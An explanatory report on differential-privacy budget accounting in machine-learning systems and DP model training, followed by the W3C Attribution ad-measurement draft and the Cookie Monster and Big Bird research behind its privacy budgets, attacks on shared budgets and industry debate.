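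Without block composition, the team trained the taxi neural network on each block separately and combined the results. The network could not learn at all from blocks of fewer than a million rides, and even with five million rides per block, its results were 8% worse than with Sage.

In a simulation with a ceiling of epsilon = 1, Sage handled up to 0.7 new models an hour and released them within a day on average. The older accounting methods could not keep up with more than 0.5 models an hour, and their release times rose above three days. At the highest load, starting with small budgets instead of spending all the available budget at once made releases four times as fast on the taxi data and twice as fast on the advertising data.

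### People, developers and separate budgets

These results are for event-level privacy, which protects a single click or ride. Someone who reads about the same illness every day leaves many clicks, and the models may reveal the pattern even if they don't reveal any single click. With a ceiling of epsilon = 1 and delta = 0, the guarantee for ten clicks together is epsilon = 10, which allows some results to be up to about 22,000 times as likely with the clicks as without them.

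Each block can instead hold all of one user's data, which gives user-level privacy. But new privacy budget then comes only from new users, so a mature company would soon run out. Lécuyer and colleagues thought a growing start-up or a hospital with a steady flow of new patients might sustain a modest number of models.

Sage also relies on developers to add the right noise. It sets how much budget a training program may use but does not check the noise the program adds. If a company believes its developers will not collude, Sage can give each of them a separate budget for the same blocks. If two developers then pooled their results, the privacy loss could reach up to twice the intended limit. Later work on web advertising proved that separate budgets for each party asking for statistics can fail.

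Sage also does little about the data collection that Geambasu criticised. Adding data is one of its two ways to compensate for noise, and the company can keep training only if new data keep arriving.

### Making the budget go further

When several training programs request the same block, Sage divides its budget evenly among them, so some may receive shares too small to use. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, including Geambasu and Lécuyer, 2021) introduced PrivateKube to address this. PrivateKube adds privacy budget to the resources allocated by Kubernetes, widely used software that assigns programs to machines in a data centre. Unlike a processor, which becomes available again when a program finishes, privacy budget cannot be reused once spent, so PrivateKube grants a program its full request or nothing.

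The scheduler also releases each block's budget gradually, so early programs cannot take it all. Each new request for a block unlocks a fixed fraction of its budget, one Nth, until all of it is available. The scheduler serves waiting programs in order of their largest request from any single block, smallest first, so overstating a request only moves a program down the list. A program among the first N to request its blocks gets its budget immediately if it asks for no more than one Nth of each block's budget.

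The team tested PrivateKube with models and statistics based on 43.4 million Amazon reviews. Under event-level privacy, it granted 13,800 requests, 67% more than a first-come, first-served policy. Under user-level privacy, it granted 6,700, or 17% more. Stronger protection also made the models less accurate. With 20 million reviews and an epsilon of 0.5, a model that sorted reviews by product category was right 72% of the time under event-level privacy and 68% under user-level privacy, compared with 77% without differential privacy. With 2.5 million reviews, accuracy fell to 68% under event-level privacy and 57% under user-level privacy.

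PrivateKube's ranking is fair but can waste budget. Suppose ten blocks each have a budget of 1. One program requests 0.5 from every block, and ten other programs each request 0.6 from a different block. If all the budget is unlocked, PrivateKube serves the program requesting 0.5 first, which leaves too little for any of the others. Without that program, all ten others could have run.

In *DPack*, Tholoniat, Cidon, Geambasu and colleagues (2022) treated the choice of which programs to run as a knapsack problem, the task of fitting as many items as possible into a limited space. They proved that finding the best schedule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do so quickly in every case, so DPack approximates it. In a workload modelled on records from Alibaba's computers, DPack ran 1.3 to 1.7 times as many programs as PrivateKube's scheduler, but it was less fair. It served 60% of the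 programs that requested no more than their fair share, while PrivateKube's scheduler served 90%.

*Turbo* (Kostopoulou, Tholoniat and colleagues, 2023), by Geambasu and four co-authors, describes a cache that saves privacy budget by reusing answers from databases that return counts, sums and averages. If an analyst repeats a question, Turbo returns the earlier noisy answer, which uses no more budget because of post-processing. It also uses past answers to build a histogram that estimates how often each possible record occurs. A good histogram can answer new questions without using more budget.

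Earlier systems relied on such histograms from the start, and each check that found one inaccurate could use three times as much privacy budget as simply answering the question. Turbo answers questions in the ordinary way at first, uses the results to improve the histogram, and switches to the histogram once it is accurate enough. On Covid and bicycle-hire data, Turbo used the budget 1.7 to 15.9 times as efficiently as the best alternative in each test. The method does not apply to model training.

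The experiments with PrivateKube and Turbo capped epsilon at 10. Kostopoulou and colleagues noted that researchers often consider values above 1 too weak to be meaningful. The comparisons of schedulers and caches still hold, but they do not show that a company could run these workloads with strong privacy protection.

### Training large models with differential privacy

All these systems need training methods that produce useful models despite the noise. The standard one is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, ordinary training calculates how to adjust the model's weights to reduce its error on a batch of examples. DP-SGD calculates the adjustment for each example separately, shrinks any that exceed a set limit, sums them and adds Gaussian noise proportional to that limit. Composition then gives the total privacy loss over all the steps.

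Kurakin, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy*, found that simply switching to DP-SGD reduced accuracy on ImageNet to near zero. The team, which included Geambasu, reached 47.9% with very large batches and a network pretrained on a public collection of photographs, but even this required an epsilon of 10. The same network reached 75% without DP. Larger networks did worse at the stronger privacy settings, because DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to every weight.

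Three years later, Google trained a language model with a billion weights entirely under DP. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an epsilon of at most 2. Training used batches of about 518,000 text sequences on 2,048 chips. The developers gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each of about a million samples of the training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised text, whereas every earlier Gemma model without DP had memorised some.

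The model performed about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. It correctly answered 51.8% of a set of school science questions, compared with 71.3% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of similar size, and 51.1% for the older GPT-2. On trivia questions it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3. The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, so, as with event-level privacy in Sage, someone whose details appear in many sequences has less protection. The training data could include the same document up to seven times.

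The tools have become easier to use. Balle and McKenna (2025), in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*, announced a free library that contains the building blocks Google used for VaultGemma and in some of its products. Developers can also start with an ordinary model and use DP only when adapting it to private data, as *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does for a tool that suggests code. This protects the private code but not the original model's training data.

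Managing a budget across an entire organisation has advanced less. Küchler and colleagues found in 2025 that organisations still mostly used DP for isolated releases. They argued that a single limit on all releases also works poorly, because the total soon becomes too large to mean much. At an epsilon of 7 or more, DP guarantees almost no protection against the strongest possible attacker, though known attacks on models are often much less effective in practice. Their system, DPolicy, therefore checks every release against several limits at once, such as a loose one for model training, a stricter one for published counts and separate ones for sensitive attributes.

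## Privacy accounting for a web advertising standard, 2024 to 2026

Advertisers want to know which ads lead to sales. The ad usually appears on one website and the purchase happens on another, so ad companies have long connected the two by tracking people across the web, mainly with third-party cookies. These small files let an outside company recognise the same browser on many sites. Apple's Safari blocked them in 2019 and Mozilla's Firefox in 2021. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for browsers, has been drafting a replacement called Attribution, and Geambasu's group designed much of its privacy accounting.

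### Measurement inside the browser

Under W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), the browser matches ads to purchases. When a news site shows an ad for shoes, the site asks the browser to save a record called an impression, which includes the shop's address, a time limit (30 days by default) and the bar of a histogram to credit if a sale follows. The bars might stand for different versions of the ad or the sites that showed it.

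When the person buys the shoes, which counts as a conversion, the shop requests a report from the browser. The browser looks for matching impressions, credits the value of the purchase to the latest one or splits it among several, and encrypts the result. The shop always receives a report, but it contains only zeros if the person saw no matching ad, has switched the feature off or has no privacy budget left for that shop. The shop cannot read the report, so it cannot tell these cases apart.

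The shop gathers reports from many browsers and sends them to an aggregation service run by two independent organisations. Each organisation can decrypt only its own share of a report, which reveals nothing without the other share, so the contents stay secret as long as one of the two is honest. Together they sum the reports, add random noise and return only the totals. They must reject any report they have already counted, or the shop could request the same total repeatedly and average out the noise.

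### Charging each browser for what it contributes

The accounting comes from *Cookie Monster* (2024), by Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, including Geambasu and a Meta engineer. They compared four earlier designs from Google, Apple, Meta and Mozilla. In one, a central service kept a single privacy budget for each advertiser and deducted from it for every query, even though most people had contributed nothing to the result. The other three kept a budget on each device, which uses less of the budget, but standard differential privacy (DP) could not describe their guarantees.

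The team showed that these designs fit individual differential privacy, which measures each device's privacy loss by its actual contribution to a query instead of the worst case. The aggregation service still sets the noise for the largest contribution any device could make. The same noise therefore better hides a device that contributes less, so that device's browser can deduct less from its budget.

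Cookie Monster divides time into periods, which last one week in the W3C draft, and gives every querier a separate budget for each period on each device. When a shop requests a report, the browser applies this rule to each week in the search:

charge = epsilon × value / maximum value, if the week contains a relevant impression

charge = 0, if it does not

Suppose the shop requests an epsilon of 0.2 and sets a maximum of $150 per purchase, and the customer spends $75. The customer saw the shop's ads in weeks 1 and 2 and bought the shoes in week 3. The browser deducts 0.2 × 75 / 150 = 0.1 from the privacy budget for each of weeks 1 and 2. It deducts nothing for week 3 because no ad appeared that week.

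If week 2's ads were removed from the record, the credit for the sale could move to an ad from week 1, which would lower one bar of the histogram and raise another. For the largest purchase allowed, the two changes add up to $300. The draft's formula is therefore based on Laplace noise with a scale of 300 / 0.2 = 1,500. This customer's purchase can cause a total change of only $150, so the deduction from the shop's budget is 150 / 1,500 = 0.1. If the shop searches only the current week, the credit cannot move to another week, and the deduction halves to 0.05.

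With this much noise, each bar will be within about $4,500 of its true value 95% of the time. That error is small for a campaign that brought in $750,000 but would make the result useless for one that brought in $5,000. The method therefore suits large advertisers better than small ones.

Tholoniat and colleagues built Cookie Monster into Chrome and tested it with a budget of epsilon = 1 per querier per week. On a synthetic data set of 24 million conversions, a large advertiser made 80 queries. The design with a central budget answered only 3.75% of them before its budget ran out. Cookie Monster answered all 80. A version of Google's on-device design, adapted to give the same kind of guarantee, also answered all 80, but Cookie Monster used up to 206 times less budget on average. Across the tests, Cookie Monster's answers were 1.16 to 2.88 times as accurate as those of the adapted Google design.

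The drawback of these savings is that the budget left on a device depends on which ads the person saw, so the browser has to keep it secret. When the budget runs out, the browser sends zeros without telling the shop, and the shop's totals come out too low. Cookie Monster can add a second query that counts, with noise, how many reports this may have affected. The shop can then discard results whose possible error is too large, but the extra query also uses some budget. The W3C draft starts each browser's week at a random hour so budgets do not all run low at the same time.

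The Chrome prototype included a page where users could see how much privacy loss each site had caused. The browser keeps this record itself, whereas XRay had to infer from outside what companies did with people's data. W3C's draft recommends that browsers offer a view of saved impressions and past reports.

### A call to other researchers

Geambasu presented this work at several universities in 2024. In the abstract of her MIT talk, *Privacy in Web Advertising*, she argued that technical difficulties were holding up reform because major companies would not commit to switching off tracking without a workable alternative. She urged privacy and security researchers to help solve these problems. If they did not help and the changes failed to improve privacy, she wrote, "the responsibility will lie with us as much as with the industry."

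By then Mozilla had put the Cookie Monster design into a proposal, and a W3C group had agreed to move it towards standardisation. W3C published the first public draft, *Privacy-Preserving Attribution*, in April 2025.

### How separate budgets can leak

Cookie Monster gave each querier its own budget, and its proof assumed that the data did not change in response to earlier results. In *Big Bird*, Tholoniat, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), again including Geambasu, revisited that assumption and proved that a querier can learn more than its budget permits even without cooperating with anyone.

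The first type of leak passes through the data. Suppose a shoe shop and a hat shop bid for the same ad space on a news site, and both base their bids on earlier measurements. One person's record slightly raises the shoe shop's noisy result, so the shoe shop bids more and wins space that would have gone to the hat shop. Fewer people then see and buy the hats, which affects the hat shop's next measurement. That measurement now depends slightly on the person's record, but the hat shop's privacy budget covers only its own queries, not the information that reached it through the shoe shop's bids.

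With n other queriers, the team constructed a case in which the hat shop's privacy loss is at least

ε + n × ε′

where ε is the hat shop's budget and ε′ is some positive amount. The excess grows in proportion to the number of other queriers. This is a worst case, which is what a DP guarantee has to cover, and it does not show how much real auctions leak.

Sage handled similar feedback by counting all models against the same budget for each block. The new proof applies to DP systems in general, so the same weakness affects Sage's option of giving each developer a separate budget.

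A shared limit causes the second type of leak, even when the data never change. Designers often add such a limit on top of separate budgets to protect against collusion. Suppose many sites measure how many people saw a certain ad, and each sends a follow-up query only if the first result is high. If the true number is high, more sites send a follow-up, and the shared budget is more likely to run out. A new site whose query fails can then infer that the number was probably high. In Attribution, the browser hides refusals by returning encrypted zeros, but a site that gets a lower total than it expected still gains a weaker clue.

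Separate budgets would be sound if every querier had entirely separate data and no shared limit ever blocked a query. The team considered this almost impossible in practice and advised against removing shared limits to achieve it. They recommended one global budget for each device and week, with every querier's reports counting against it. This budget then limits both kinds of leak, because they start from results already counted against it.

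### Protecting a shared budget

Any website can use Attribution, so a hostile one could use up a shared budget and stop everyone else from measuring. With a global budget of 8 and a limit of 1 per querier, an attacker needs only eight web domains. When a person visits one malicious page, it saves ads for all eight domains and then redirects the browser through them. Each domain requests a report that uses its full limit. For the rest of the week, honest shops receive zeros from that browser.

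Simple limits do not solve this. A cap on the number of requests would mostly restrict honest sites, since most of their requests find no matching ad and use no privacy budget. A cap on hourly budget use would not stop an attacker who drains the budget slowly.

Big Bird relies on a feature of honest measurement, which is that a charge requires a person to see an ad on one site and then do something on another. It adds three limits for each week:

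- Each impression site has a quota for the privacy loss that its ads can cause.
- Each conversion site has a quota for the privacy loss that reports requested there can cause.
- A single user action, such as a click, can bring only two or three domains into play.

A charge must fit within the querier's budget, the global budget and every relevant quota. If it exceeds any of them, the browser leaves that week's impressions out of the report and deducts nothing. In the shoe example, suppose the shop and an advertising company working for it each request a report. The browser deducts 0.1 from each company's own budget for week 1, and 0.2 from the global budget and from the quota of each of the two sites involved.

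To choose the sizes, a browser maker estimates how many sites a typical device involves in one period. If at most M impression sites and N conversion sites cause charges, and at most n conversion sites draw on the same impression site, then

global budget = max(N, n × M) × budget per querier

This version leaves out an allowance for advertising companies that measure on behalf of several shops. In records from the ad company Criteo, the values N = 4, M = 2 and n = 4 cover about 85% of devices. With a budget of 1 per querier, the global budget is 8.

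The team tested Big Bird on 30 days of Criteo data from 1.4 million devices. They simulated an attacker who controlled 25 domains and had the traffic of the ten busiest sites, and measured the error in honest advertisers' totals:

| Design | Situation | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| All three designs | No attack | 5.2% |
| Separate budgets only | Attack | 5.2% |
| Global budget without quotas | Attack | 48.5% |
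| Big Bird | Attacker who guesses which domains have quota left | 5.5% |
| Big Bird | Attacker who knows every device's remaining quotas | 28.6% |

Guessing works poorly because one exhausted domain in a request cancels the whole charge. Real attackers probably fall between the last two rows because the browser hides the quotas. An all-knowing attacker who controlled only the sites ranked 41st to 50th in popularity caused an error of 10.9%, so serious damage requires popular sites as well as cheap domain names.

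Setting the quotas too low or too high increased the error. With an impression-site quota of 0.5, the median error was 14.0% even without an attack, because honest sites ran out of quota. With a quota of 5, the attacker could drain enough of the global budget to raise the error to about 20%. A quota of 2 avoided both problems on these data. However, the records came from one advertising company, and Tholoniat and colleagues noted that browsers serving several companies would probably face a heavier load.

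Big Bird does not stop bots from faking impressions and purchases to distort the totals. It also does not stop a malicious partner from using up an honest site's quota. An attacker with many domains, visitors and clicks can still do substantial damage. The team suggested that browsers might require sites to register before using Attribution, a policy measure separate from budget accounting.

### What the draft adopted

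According to the Big Bird paper, the risk of exhausting the shared budget had kept the draft from wide review, the stage at which W3C seeks comments from outside the working group. The editors adopted Big Bird's method and added a section on the limits of separate budgets. The draft of 10 September 2026 has budgets for each site, a global budget, impression-site quotas and a limit on how many sites one user action can activate. It has no separate quota for conversion sites, but every report requested on a site counts against that site's own budget, which has much the same effect.

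W3C's editors and the Big Bird team disagree about which budget protects people. The team holds that the global budget provides the privacy guarantee and that separate budgets only help share out measurement fairly. The editors accept the proof but call the per-site budgets the primary protection. They point out that a global budget large enough for many sites is too loose to be meaningful alone, and they treat it as a fallback against coordinated attacks.

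The numbers support the editors' concern. At an epsilon of 8, a week of someone's ad history can make some results about 3,000 times as likely, compared with 2.7 times at an epsilon of 1. But the stricter figure depends on assumptions that the editors say cannot hold in practice. Users therefore have a sound guarantee only at the weak level. The stronger guarantee is approximate, and nobody has measured how far real advertising exceeds it. Both guarantees cover one browser for one week, so a person with a phone and a laptop has two sets of budgets, which renew every week.

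In September 2026, the standard was still a Working Draft, a status that does not imply W3C's endorsement. The next step was to become a Candidate Recommendation. All the major browser makers had taken part in the work. Firefox had a prototype, and the Big Bird team had added their code to it. Digiday's *W3C Attribution API prompts debate over the future of web measurement* reports that Google had scaled back its own earlier measurement system but continued to support the W3C effort.

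### Objections from users, researchers and the industry

Mozilla started a trial of an early version in Firefox in July 2024 and left it on by default. That September the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that Mozilla had not asked users first. The W3C editors argue for including everyone because the noise stays the same size however many people take part, so it distorts a larger total less. They also require browsers to provide an off switch that websites cannot detect. Neither point addresses noyb's objection, which concerns consent rather than how much a site can learn. The editors acknowledge that users benefit only indirectly, through free content that advertising pays for.

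Another dispute concerns the standard's scope. Attribution covers measurement but not targeting, the choice of who sees which ad. The Big Bird paper cites *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2026) as part of the debate over this restriction. Limiting measurement does not remove the risks of targeting, such as an insurer learning from a click that someone may be ill, an example given by the XRay team. Geambasu and her co-authors replied that the debate is about what the standard should protect, not whether its guarantees hold. They called measurement a sensible place to start because it can be separated from targeting, and noted that some US privacy laws already treat the two differently.

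People in the advertising industry worry about who will control measurement. Don Marti, a consultant, told Digiday that the design closely resembles Google's earlier system. Toohey (2026) reports Marti's view that it mainly benefits the largest technology companies in *When Meta, Google, and Apple agree on "privacy," watch your wallet*. James Rosewell of the pressure group Movement for an Open Web argued that the design could give browser makers too much influence. Aram Zucker-Scharff of *The Washington Post*, who co-chairs the working group, replied that the work began before Google's programme and that the group does everything in public. Open meetings address the concern about secrecy, but browsers would still store the impressions, enforce the budgets and choose which aggregation services to trust.

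AdExchanger's opinion piece *The W3C is making a critical mistake about measuring advertising effectiveness* argues that matching ads to purchases does not show that the ads caused the purchases. For example, someone who has already decided to buy shoes may see an ad on the way to the shop's website. The W3C editors agree and recommend randomised trials, in which some people see the ad and others do not. Attribution can count sales in each group, but the web has no standard way to keep a person in the same group across sites.

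### Ties to the companies involved

Geambasu's CV lists a $126,000 gift from Meta for work on advertising standards in 2025 and 2026. It also lists a 2024 proposal written with Meta and Mozilla staff, one of the four designs that the Cookie Monster paper compared. Benjamin Case of Meta and Martin Thomson of Mozilla, who co-wrote the Big Bird paper, edit the W3C draft. The Big Bird paper discloses that Meta employed Geambasu part-time during the project and that Google did so afterwards, and states that Geambasu did the work exclusively as part of research at Columbia.

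Outsiders can check the proofs and the published code, and the second paper exposed a flaw in the team's first analysis. The ties to Meta and Google matter more for the choice of goal, because both companies earn most of their revenue from advertising and have an interest in keeping it measurable.
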